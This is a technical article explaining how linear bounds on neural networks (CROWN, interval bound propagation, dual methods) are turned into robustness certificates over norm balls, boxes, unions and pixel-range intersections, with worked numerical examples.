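# Turning linear bounds on neural networks into numbers: norm balls, patches, word substitutions and other input sets

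## From a linear bound to a guarantee

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The usual test case is an image classifier, which computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can change that output, and an attacker can search for them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change of a stated kind will alter the output.

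The proof concerns one network, one input x0 that the network classifies correctly, and a perturbation set, which is the set of all inputs for which the guarantee must hold. Most often, this set allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) describe this set as every image between a darkest and a lightest version of the original. There are too many such images to check one at a time. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so even two allowed values per pixel would give 2^784 images.

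A failed attack does not prove that the network classifies every image in the set correctly either. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with an image of an eight and ε = 0.1. They ran a standard gradient-based attack for 200 steps from 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image in the same set that the network classified as a two.

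### What a positive margin proves

The statement to prove is an inequality between scores. For the correct class c and a rival class t, the margin is

m(x) = score of c at x − score of t at x.

If m(x) is above 0 for every x in the perturbation set, no permitted change can raise the score of the rival class t above that of c. To prove this, the verifier needs only a positive lower bound, a number above 0 that m(x) never falls below on the set, rather than the exact minimum of m. A ten-class classifier has nine rivals, so nine positive lower bounds, one for each rival, prove that the predicted class stays the same over the whole set.

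A negative lower bound does not prove the network safe or unsafe, because the true minimum may be positive or negative. In this case, a verifier that relies on bounds alone returns "unknown", as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. Some verifiers then split the perturbation set into smaller pieces and bound each piece separately, a strategy known as branch-and-bound.

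The exact minimum is hard to compute. For networks built from ReLUs, the most common activation function, finding the smallest harmful change to an input is NP-complete. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Their own method, CROWN, bounds the network by a linear function of the input instead of solving the problem exactly. Linear bounds are still in use. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines them with branch-and-bound, won the field's annual competition in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

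### Replacing the network by a linear function

A ReLU turns a neuron's pre-activation z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, into max(z, 0). Everything else in a simple network is already linear, so only the ReLUs need linear bounds.

Suppose the verifier knows pre-activation bounds for a neuron, two numbers with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and the linear description is exact. The trouble comes when l < 0 < u. The ReLU then has a kink inside the range, and the verifier traps it between two lines:

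αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Replacing an activation function with these simpler bounds is called a relaxation, and the bounds hold only when z is between l and u. The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over that interval. The lower slope α can be chosen freely. CROWN sets it to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, while a later variant, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient steps.

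The backward pass starts from the margin and works towards the input, here for a lower bound:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by one of its lines: the lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, the upper line if the weight is negative. The new expression can only be smaller than the old one.
3. Write each z as the weighted sum that defines it. The expression now depends on the outputs of the layer before.
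4. Repeat until only the input x remains.

The procedure leaves a linear bound a·x + b, where the coefficient vector a has one entry per input feature. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the procedure to the backpropagation used in training. Both visit the same nodes in the same order, but this procedure carries linear bounds instead of derivatives.

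Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to follow by hand. With the variables renamed, it has two pixels, x1 and x2, each anywhere from −1 to 1, and these layers:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, with ReLU outputs h1 and h2
- z3 = h1 + h2 and z4 = h1 − h2, with ReLU outputs h3 and h4
- score A = h3 + h4 + 1 and score B = h4

To bound the largest possible value of z3, we replace each ReLU with its upper line, which is 0.5z + 1 because z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2. This gives z3 ≤ 0.5z1 + 0.5z2 + 2. Writing z1 and z2 in terms of the pixels turns this into z3 ≤ x1 + 2, which is a linear bound with a = (1, 0) and b = 2.

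### Concretization and its two uses

A linear bound is still a function of x. To get a number out of it, the verifier must find its worst value over the perturbation set S. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, call this step concretization:

lower number = minimum of a·x + b over all x in S, for a linear lower bound

upper number = maximum of a·x + b over all x in S, for a linear upper bound

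In the small network, x1 + 2 is at most 3 when x1 is at most 1, so z3 never exceeds 3. The true maximum is 2; the difference comes from the relaxation, since the maximization was exact. For a margin, we check whether the lower number is above 0. The difficulty of finding the minimum depends entirely on S. For norm balls, the minimum has a closed formula involving the dual norm, while for a set of permitted word substitutions, Xu and colleagues use a small dynamic program.

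Concretization gives the final bound on the margin, but it is also part of the usual way to get tight values of l and u for every hidden neuron, which the backward pass needs. The verifier treats the hidden neuron as if it were the output, runs a backward pass from it to the input, and concretizes the two resulting linear bounds over S. The bound z3 ≤ 3 is an example. The verifier does this for the first hidden layer, uses the results to draw the ReLU lines there, moves on to the second layer, and reaches the margin last.

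In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the whole method as a recursion whose base case is the minimum of a linear function over the input set. Every bound on every neuron eventually calls this base case. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) notes that intermediate layers typically contain orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one. Most of the calls are therefore for bounds on intermediate neurons. The repeated minimization takes substantial computation and affects many bounds.

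Looser intermediate bounds give a neuron a looser relaxation. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation truly ranges from −1 to 1. The upper line then passes 0.5 above the ReLU at z = 0, and with a lower slope of 0 the area between the two lines is 1. If the verifier can establish only the range −2 to 2, the gap at zero doubles and the area becomes 4. A neuron that truly ranges from 0.1 to 2 needs no relaxation, but a slack lower bound of −0.5 makes the verifier treat it as unstable and relax it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives both effects as reasons to refine the intermediate bounds before the final pass, since refinement leaves fewer unstable neurons and a smaller relaxation for each one that remains.

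Wider relaxations in one layer loosen the linear bounds for the next, which widens the ranges there and, in turn, the relaxations. When the verifier reaches the margin, a and b already include the accumulated loss, so computing the final minimum exactly cannot remove it. A verifier that replaces S with a larger but more convenient set therefore loses tightness at every layer, not just at the end.

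An incorrect range is worse than a loose one. Suppose the computed range is −1 to 1 but the pre-activation can reach 3. At 3, the upper line gives 2 while the ReLU outputs 3, so the line is no longer an upper bound, and a positive number at the end of the computation no longer proves anything.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces pre-activation bounds with less computation. It passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the largest. At a ReLU, it applies the function to both bounds. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. However, IBP ignores how neurons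 depend on one another, which can make its bounds looser. In the small network, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2, so IBP gives z3 an upper bound of 4, where the linear bound gave 3. Xu and colleagues describe a common compromise in which IBP supplies the ranges of the hidden neurons and a single backward pass bounds the output.

Linear bounds usually beat IBP, but they can do much worse on networks trained specifically to have good IBP bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used both IBP and CROWN to verify MNIST classifiers trained this way. At ε = 0.3, IBP failed to prove correct classification for 10.68% of test images, while CROWN failed for 65.26%. CROWN can be looser than IBP, for example, when its lower line has slope 1, because that line allows a ReLU output as low as l, which is negative, whereas IBP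 never lets the output fall below 0.

### Bounding the margin in one piece

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) mentions two ways to turn bounds into a certificate. The verifier can check that the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score, or it can directly bound each margin (the correct class's score minus another class's score) and check that every lower bound is above 0. Both checks are valid, but the second is better.

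The small network shows by how much. Suppose A is the correct class. Singh and colleagues obtain a range of 1 to 5.5 for score A and 0 to 2 for score B. Subtracting the worst cases gives 1 − 2 = −1, which proves nothing. Now write the margin first:

A − B = (h3 + h4 + 1) − h4 = h3 + 1.

The neuron h4 no longer appears. A ReLU output is never negative, so the margin is at least 1, which completes the proof. The bound is exact, because the margin equals 1 when both pixels are 0.

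Separate bounds are weak partly because the image that minimizes A need not be the one that maximizes B. Subtracting the two linear bounds before concretizing makes both use the same x, but this does not improve the result here. The linear lower bound for A is the constant 1, the linear upper bound for B is 0.25(x1 + x2) + 1.5, and the minimum of their difference over the permitted pixels is again −1. By then the verifier has already relaxed h4 twice, once downwards for A and once upwards for B, and the two relaxations do not cancel, so the subtraction has to come before the backward pass.

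In practice this takes almost no extra work. Zhang and colleagues, in the CROWN paper, replace the last layer's weights with those of class c minus those of class t. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes this as an extra linear layer that computes the score differences, and calls it a common trick. Gowal and colleagues do the equivalent for IBP by merging the last linear layer with the property to be proved.

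### A three-feature example

Once the backward pass is over, the network itself plays no further part in concretization. All that remains is a, b and S, so a very small example can show what different perturbation sets do. Let the input have three features, and let the linear lower bound on the margin have

a = (2, −3, 6), b = 1.2, at the input x0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.05).

At x0 itself the bound equals 2(0.5) − 3(0.5) + 6(0.05) + 1.2 = 1.0. A perturbed input is x0 + d, where d lists the change to each feature. The bound becomes 1.0 + a·d, and concretization is the search for the permitted d that makes a·d as small as possible. If some permitted d brings a·d down to −1 or lower, the certificate fails. Lowering the first or third feature reduces the bound, as does raising the second. The third feature has the most effect per unit of change, but if the features are pixel intensities between 0 and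 1, it can fall by only 0.05.

Holding a and b fixed is a simplification that isolates the last step, so that any difference in the final number comes from the set alone. A real verifier would recompute the linear bound for each set, because the ReLU lines depend on the pre-activation bounds, which depend on S. This matters even when only the size of the set changes. In Zhang and colleagues' final formula, ε appears as a plain multiplier, but it also affects the coefficients, so they cannot solve for the largest safe ε directly. They find it by binary search, recomputing all the pre-activation bounds for each trial value.

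## Closed forms for l-infinity, l-2 and l-1 balls

In most robustness research, the perturbation set is a norm ball, and for norm balls the search for the worst d has an exact answer in closed form. A norm measures the size of a change d with a single number. Verifiers mostly use three:

- the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single feature
- the l-2 norm, which is the ordinary length √(d1² + … + dn²)
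- the l-1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, |d1| + … + |dn|

The three norms belong to one family, ‖d‖_p = (|d1|^p + … + |dn|^p)^(1/p) with p ≥ 1, where l-infinity is the limit as p grows. The ball of radius ε around x0 contains every x0 + d with ‖d‖_p ≤ ε. With two features, the l-infinity ball is a square, the l-2 ball is a disc, and the l-1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes through x0.

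### The lower bound and the inputs that reach it

Hölder's inequality limits the size of a·d. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

|a·d| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖d‖_p.

The l-q norm is the dual of the l-p norm, so the bound uses the l-1 norm of a for an l-infinity ball, the l-infinity norm for an l-1 ball, and the l-2 norm for an l-2 ball. To prove Hölder's inequality when p is strictly between 1 and infinity, we scale a and d so that ‖a‖_q and ‖d‖_p both equal 1, then apply Young's inequality, st ≤ s^q/q + t^p/p, to each product |a_i||d_i|. The right-hand sides add up to 1/q + 1/p = 1. When p is 1 or infinity, the inequality holds because the sum of the products |a_i||d_i| is at most the largest absolute entry of one vector times the sum of the absolute entries of the other.

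Every permitted d has ‖d‖_p ≤ ε, so a·d is at least −ε‖a‖_q. Adding the value of the linear bound at x0 gives

a·x + b ≥ a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖_q for every x in the ball.

For a linear upper bound, the same argument gives a·x0 + b + ε‖a‖_q as the upper number.

The argument so far gives a lower bound, but the true minimum could be higher. The bound is exact if some permitted d attains it, and we can write down such a d for each of the three norms.

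In the l-infinity ball, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The worst change sets d_i to −ε where a_i is positive and to +ε where a_i is negative. Feature i then contributes −ε|a_i|, and the total is −ε‖a‖_1.

In the l-2 ball, the worst change is d = −εa/‖a‖_2, which points directly opposite to a, has length ε and gives a·d = −ε‖a‖_2. It changes each feature in proportion to that feature's coefficient.

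In the l-1 ball, the absolute changes to the features sum to at most ε. A unit of change has the most effect when applied to the feature with the largest |a_i|, so the worst change puts all of ε there, which gives −ε times the largest |a_i|. For p between 1 and infinity, the worst change has |d_i| proportional to |a_i|^(q−1).

The three-feature example has a = (2, −3, 6), and its linear bound equals 1.0 at x0. The l-1 norm of a is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, the l-2 norm is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and the l-infinity norm is 6. With ε = 0.1, the results are:

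| Ball | Dual norm of a | Worst change d | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 11 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 |
| l-2 | 7 | (−0.029, 0.043, −0.086) | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| l-1 | 6 | (0, 0, −0.1) | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

Only the l-infinity check fails. The linear bound reaches −0.1 at x = (0.4, 0.6, −0.05), but the margin lies on or above the bound, so it may still be positive there. The third feature is also below 0 in all three worst inputs, so a verifier that only considers inputs in the valid pixel range can get a higher minimum.

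### The same term in CROWN and in convex duality

Zhang and colleagues state the result for a whole network as Corollary 3.3 of the CROWN paper. Take any p ≥ 1, any ε > 0 and any output f_j of the network. If a and b come from the linear lower bound, and a′ and b′ from the linear upper bound, then every x in the ball satisfies

a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖_q ≤ f_j(x) ≤ a′·x0 + b′ + ε‖a′‖_q.

The constants b and b′ collect the biases of all the layers and the intercepts of the lines that replace the activation functions. The proof substitutes x = x0 + εy, where y has norm at most 1, and moves the factor ε outside the maximum. The remaining maximum is the dual norm by definition. The vectors a and a′ usually differ because the two backward passes use different lines at the same neuron. In Fast-Lin, an earlier method that CROWN generalizes, the two lines at each neuron are parallel, so a = a′ and the verifier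 needs only one norm for both bounds.

A verifier can also concretize a whole layer's bounds at once. Xu and colleagues stack the coefficient vectors as the rows of a matrix and take the l-q norm of each row.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same term from linear programming duality in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). They minimize the margin over all inputs in the ball and all neuron values that satisfy the relaxed ReLU constraints. This is a linear program, and its dual is a maximization problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. The verifier therefore needs only a feasible dual solution, not an optimal one, and can compute it with a backward pass through the network. For an l-infinity ball, the resulting bound contains the term −ε‖ν‖_1, where ν is the vector that the backward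 pass produces at the input.

The version for an arbitrary norm comes from Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Their lower bound is

−ν·x0 − ε‖ν‖_* − (one term for each later layer),

where ‖ν‖_* is the dual norm. Setting a = −ν turns this into the CROWN formula, since a vector and its negative have the same norm. To derive the ε term, they replace the constraint that x lies in the ball with a penalty, which is 0 inside the ball and infinite outside. Minimizing over x then leaves minus the largest value of ν·x over the ball. That largest value is the support function of the ball at ν, and it equals ν·x0 + ε‖ν‖_*. Both routes therefore solve the same small maximization problem at the input.

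The dual backward pass and CROWN can also match in the hidden layers. At an unstable ReLU, the dual pass multiplies by u/(u − l). CROWN does the same, and the constants also agree, if its lower line has slope u/(u − l), as in Fast-Lin.

Wong and colleagues point out that when a two-layer network is trained on these bounds, the loss contains the norm term, ε times the l-1 norm of a product of the weight matrices, so it penalizes large weights as a regularizer does. In their experiments, this penalty often drove many filters and weights to exactly zero, and much of the capacity of large networks went unused.

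### Boxes and separate radii for each feature

An l-infinity ball is a box with equal sides. In a general box, feature i ranges from L_i to U_i. Let a⁺ be the vector a with its negative entries set to 0, and a⁻ the vector a with its positive entries set to 0. The minimum over the box is then

a⁺·L + a⁻·U + b.

Features with positive coefficients take their lowest values, and features with negative coefficients take their highest. In the example, L = (0.4, 0.4, −0.05) and U = (0.6, 0.6, 0.15), so the formula gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 1.8 + 1.2 = −0.1, as before. A box with n features has 2^n corners, but the signs of a determine the worst one, so no search is needed. IBP applies the same rule at every layer, using the ranges from the previous layer as the box.

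Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, use the rule for the first hidden layer, where it gives the exact range of every pre-activation because no ReLU has been applied yet. In later layers, they compute both IBP and linear-relaxation bounds, and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each neuron.

They also give each feature its own radius. Let r be the vector of radii, and let the perturbation set contain every x0 + d with d_i = r_i v_i and ‖v‖_p ≤ 1. For two features, this set is a rectangle under the l-infinity norm and an ellipse under the l-2 norm. Since a·d is the sum of a_i r_i v_i, the radii can move from the change to the coefficients, and the lower bound becomes

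a·x0 + b − ‖a⊙r‖_q,

where a⊙r is the vector with entries a_i r_i. Suppose the third feature of the example can change by only 0.02, so that r = (0.1, 0.1, 0.02). Then a⊙r = (0.2, −0.3, 0.12), with l-1, l-2 and l-infinity norms of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.3. The lower bounds for the l-infinity, l-2 and l-1 versions of the set rise to 0.38, 0.62 and 0.7, and all three checks now pass.

Separate radii are especially useful outside image recognition. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, study malware detection, credit scoring and spam detection, where features differ in scale and meaning. If a malicious Android app needs permission to read the phone's location, an attacker cannot remove that permission without breaking the malware, so this feature should have radius 0, which removes its coefficient from the norm. In EMBER, a dataset that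 describes each Windows program with 2,381 features, the attacks they examined added bytes to a file and changed only three groups of features.

Correlations between features call for a more general set. The number of dependents on a credit application is related to the applicant's age, for example, so changing one feature alone may produce an unrealistic applicant. Erdemir and colleagues use sets of the form ‖Ωd‖_p ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. A diagonal Ω gives feature i the radius ε/Ω_ii, while other matrices can take correlations into account. One of their choices limits the Mahalanobis distance √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. The same substitution as before then gives the lower bound

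a·x0 + b − ε√(aᵀΣa).

The square root is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, so the bound falls by ε standard deviations. A change that goes against the data's usual correlations is large under this distance, so the set allows less of it.

Liu and colleagues treat the radii as unknowns and search for the verifiable box with the largest volume. If a and b stay fixed, the example can be solved by hand. The certificate requires 2r1 + 3r2 + 6r3 < 1, and the product of the radii is largest when the three terms are equal, so the radii are just under 1/6, 1/9 and 1/18. The volume is 37% greater than that of the largest verifiable cube, whose half-width is just under 1/11. In a real network a and b depend on r, so Liu and colleagues instead compute the gradient of the output bounds with respect to the radii and use it in a standard constrained optimization method. Their boxes had larger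 volumes than the uniform ones, and robustly trained networks had larger boxes than normally trained ones.

### Comparing radii across norms

The example passed two checks and failed one at the same ε, but the three sets differ greatly in size. For any given radius, the l-1 ball lies inside the l-2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. The dual norms follow a matching order, since the l-1 norm of a is at least its l-2 norm, which is at least its l-infinity norm. An l-infinity certificate at radius ε therefore also covers the l-2 and l-1 balls of radius ε, but a certificate for a smaller ball may not cover a larger one.

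The difference grows with the number of features. At a corner of the box, all n features have moved by ε, so the corner is √(nε²) = ε√n from x0 in the l-2 norm. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is 28ε. In the l-1 norm, the same corner is 784ε away.

The dual norms grow correspondingly. If all n coefficients of a have size c, then the l-infinity norm of a is c, the l-2 norm is c√n and the l-1 norm is cn. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) describes this effect for a different type of classifier, with the gradient of the output in place of a. The certificate for l-1 balls uses the size of the gradient's largest entry, whereas the one for l-infinity balls uses the gradient's l-1 norm, which grows in proportion to the input size.

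One way to convert a guarantee is to enclose one set in another. The l-2 ball of radius ε√n contains the box of half-width ε, so a certificate for the ball also covers the box, but the bound is looser. In the example, the enclosing ball has radius 0.1√3 and gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.7√3, or about −0.21, compared with −0.1 for the box itself.

Wong and colleagues matched the sets by volume instead. They paired a box of half-width ε with an l-2 ball of radius ε√(n/π), which is somewhat larger than the radius that gives equal volume. For MNIST and ε = 0.1, the radius is 1.58, about half the smallest distance they measured between any two digits in the dataset (3.24).

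Even sets of similar volume contain different images. The l-2 ball of radius 1.58 allows two pixels to switch from black to white, a change of length √2 (about 1.41). The box allows no pixel to change by more than 0.1, but its corners are 2.8 from the center, far outside the ball. Wong and colleagues trained the same small network architecture for each set using exact norms. Verified accuracy on MNIST was 95.5% for the box and 43.5% for the ball.

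For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the gap was much smaller. Their residual network reached a verified accuracy of 53.9% for a box of half-width 2/255 and 52.0% for an l-2 ball of radius 36/255. However, that radius fits the rule only for n = 1,024, the number of pixel positions. Each position has three colour values, so the input has 3,072 features, and the rule would give about 63/255. The l-2 ball was therefore much too small to match the box's volume, so the two figures are a poor comparison of the norms.

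### Searching for the largest certified radius

If a and b did not depend on ε, a single division would give the largest certified radius. In the example, the bound equals 1 at x0, so the radii would be 1/11, 1/7 and 1/6 (about 0.091, 0.143 and 0.167) for the l-infinity, l-2 and l-1 balls. In a real network a and b change with ε, so CROWN runs a binary search for each rival class. It increases ε when the bounds from Corollary 3.3 rule out the rival, decreases it when they do not, and stops at a chosen tolerance.

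Every radius that passes the check is valid, even if the search misses a larger one. The radius valid against all rival classes is the smallest of the individual rivals' radii.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues reported the following radii for ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Each figure is an average over 100 random test images, excluding misclassified ones, with one randomly chosen rival class per image. The number in brackets is the average size of the change an attack needed to make the network output the rival class.

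| Network | l-infinity radius | l-2 radius | l-1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.0335 (0.129) | 0.685 (1.88) | 4.18 (17.3) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00997 (0.130) | 0.228 (1.89) | 1.88 (17.2) |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00169 (0.0218) | 0.0750 (0.973) | 1.09 (22.2) |

The smallest change that produces the rival class lies between the two numbers in each cell. On MNIST, attacks on the four-layer network needed changes of almost the same size as attacks on the two-layer network, but the certified radii fell by a factor of 2 to 3. Since the final minimization is exact for both networks, this suggests that much of the gap comes from relaxation in the hidden layers. The comparison with Fast-Lin also suggests this. CROWN and Fast-Lin use the same final formula, but CROWN's radii were 8% to 28% larger across all the ReLU networks in the paper because it chooses a different lower line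 for each unstable ReLU.

The radii in the three columns also allow different changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The average l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 is less than half a step, so a ball of that size around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. The l-2 radius of 0.0750 is about 19 steps, which is enough to change one colour value by 19 steps or 365 values by one step each.

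Computing the radius directly for each norm gave much better results than converting it from another norm. On the two-layer MNIST network, the l-2 radius of 0.685 guarantees safety in a box of half-width 0.685/28, or about 0.024. Direct calculation for the box gave 0.0335, which is 37% larger. Converting in the other direction is far worse, because the l-infinity certificate covers an l-2 ball of radius only 0.0335 instead of 0.685.

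The same formula works for networks with other activation functions, because concretization depends only on a and b. Zhang and colleagues also computed radii in all three norms for networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations, which took about 20% more computation than for ReLU.

### Quadratic bounds

A parabola can follow an activation function more closely than a straight line can. Suppose a pre-activation z ranges from −1 to 1. The curve (z² + z)/2 stays on or below the ReLU and touches it at −1, 0 and 1. The area between the curve and the ReLU is 1/6. For a lower line αz, the area is 1/2 for any slope α between 0 and 1.

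Zhang and colleagues extend CROWN to such bounds by adding a term ηz² to the lines. For a two-layer network, the lower bound on the output then has the form

xᵀQx + 2p·x + s,

where Q is a matrix, p is a vector and s is a number. The formula with the dual norm no longer applies. The worst input depends on Q as well as p, and it may lie inside the ball instead of on its boundary.

How hard the minimization is depends on the signs of the quadratic terms. Q equals WᵀDW, where W holds the weights of the first layer and D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per hidden neuron. If D has both positive and negative entries, the function can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the minimization is in general not convex. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues use an upward-curving parabola as the lower bound of each activation function and keep a straight line as the upper bound.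 In a lower bound on the output, the parabolas then have positive weights, so no entry of D is negative and the problem is convex. They solve it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill and moves the point back into the ball if it has left. They found that this usually converges within a few iterations.

Stopping gradient descent early can give a number slightly too high to be a valid lower bound, because every point it visits has a value at or above the true minimum. The linear formula can fix this. A convex function never falls below its tangent at any point, and the tangent is linear in x, so minimizing the tangent at the final point with the dual norm gives a valid lower bound. This bound is close to the true minimum if the descent has nearly converged.

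In deeper networks, substituting one quadratic bound into another would produce fourth-degree terms. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the substitution after one hidden layer and minimize over the ranges of the neurons in the layer before it, instead of over the input ball. In their comparison on small networks, the quadratic version was among the methods that certified the largest radii, but they ran it only on two-layer networks.

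## General rules, valid ranges and extra constraints

The dual norm gives the answer for a single ball, but many perturbation sets combine several simpler sets. An image may have to stay inside a ball and also inside the valid pixel range, or an attacker may be free to choose between two kinds of change. For such sets, it helps to treat the result of the last step as a function of the coefficient vector. The support function of a set S is

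σ_S(a) = the largest value of a·x over all x in S.

On an input set S, a linear upper bound a·x + b is at most σ_S(a) + b, where σ_S(a) is the largest value of a·x over S. A linear lower bound a·x + b is at least b − σ_S(−a), because the smallest value of a·x is minus the largest value of (−a)·x.

Support functions are also common in reachability analysis, which computes the states that a physical system can reach. According to *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026), evaluating the support function in a few directions typically takes less computation than working with the sets themselves. A verifier benefits in the same way because it needs σ_S only at the coefficient vectors from its backward passes.

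### Rules for combining sets

A few rules give the support function of a combined set from those of its parts. Most of them appear in one lemma in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018), and each takes a line or two to prove.

Replacing a set S with its convex hull does not change the maximum of a·x. Each point of the hull is a weighted average of points in S, so its value of a·x is the same weighted average of their values and cannot exceed the largest of them. The hull also contains S, so its maximum cannot be smaller. *Convex and Nonconvex Sublinear Regression with Application to Data-driven Learning* (2022) notes that the support function determines a compact set only up to its convex hull.

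Concretization can therefore be exact even when S is not convex. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this for images in which only a few pixels may change. However, if a verifier uses S only in concretization, it finds the same ranges in the first hidden layer for S as for its hull, draws the same ReLU lines, and ends with the same bound on the margin, so it cannot certify S if the network misclassifies any input in the hull.

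The support function of a union is the larger of the two sets' support functions, σ_{S∪T}(a) = max(σ_S(a), σ_T(a)), because a point that maximizes a linear function over the union lies in one set or the other. Suppose an attacker may use either an l-1 ball of radius ε₁ or an l-infinity ball of radius ε_∞ around the same input. The support function for the allowed changes to the input is then max(ε₁‖a‖_∞, ε_∞‖a‖_1). Because ‖a‖_2² ≤ ‖a‖_1‖a‖_∞, this is at least √(ε₁ε_∞)‖a‖_2, so the convex hull of the union contains an l-2 ball of radius √(ε₁ε_∞). With 784 pixels, ε₁ = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.01, that radius is 0.1, while the largest l-2 ball inside the union itself has a radius of about 0.037. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) uses this difference to obtain guarantees for other norms from the l-1 and l-infinity balls. The argument works only if one linear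 bound holds on the whole hull, so two separate certificates with different linear bounds are not enough.

If two parts of the input vary independently, their support functions add, because each part can take its worst value regardless of the other. The vector a splits into one part for each. For an image in an l-2 ball of radius ε and a sensor reading that can change by r, the numerical lower bound falls by ε times the l-2 norm of the image coefficients plus r times the absolute value of the sensor coefficient. Xu and colleagues build their software around this rule. In it, every input has its own set, an input that does not vary has a set with one point, and even the network's weights can count as inputs.

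If x = Mw + c for some w in a set W, then a·x = (Mᵀa)·w + a·c. The verifier therefore only has to solve the problem over W, with coefficient vector Mᵀa, and add the constant a·c. W may have far fewer dimensions than the image. This rule applies to sets of brightness changes and latent codes.

Intersections are harder. A point in both S and T satisfies both bounds, so σ_{S∩T}(a) is at most the smaller of σ_S(a) and σ_T(a). This minimum is a valid bound but often a loose one, because the worst point of S may lie outside T and the worst point of T outside S. *On Reduction of Exhausters via a Support Function Representation* (2020) points out that the minimum can differ from σ_{S∩T}(a) even when the sets overlap.

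Finding the exact value requires an optimization. For any split a = a′ + a″, every x in both sets satisfies a·x = a′·x + a″·x ≤ σ_S(a′) + σ_T(a″). Every split therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the verifier minimizes this bound over splits. *Extremality of Convex Sets with Some Applications* (2016) proves that the best split gives the exact value for convex sets under a condition on how they overlap. In finite dimensions, *Fenchel Conjugate of Set-Valued Mappings* (2023) shows that two polyhedra only need to have a point in common. If just one set is a polyhedron, it must contain a point in the relative interior of the other. A box that contains the center of an l-2 ball meets this condition.

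### Keeping a ball inside the valid range

The most common intersection is between a norm ball and the range [0, 1] of pixel values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, argue that an image attack should treat this intersection as its real search space. They give typical radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l-2 and 12 for l-1. The range matters most for l-1, because at ε = 12 the l-1 formula from the previous section allows one pixel value to change by 12, although no value can change by more than 1.

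In the three-feature example, with a = (2, −3, 6), b = 1.2, x0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the effect on each ball is:

| Ball | Bound without the range | Bound with the range | Worst change within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −0.1 | 0.2 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.05) |
| l-2 | 0.3 | 0.39 | (−0.048, 0.072, −0.05) |
| l-1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | (0, 0.05, −0.05) |

The l-infinity check now passes.

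For the l-infinity ball, the verifier clips each feature's interval to [0, 1] and applies the box formula. The third interval shrinks from [−0.05, 0.15] to [0, 0.15], and the bound is 0.8 − 1.8 + 0 + 1.2 = 0.2. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so clipping halves their intervals.

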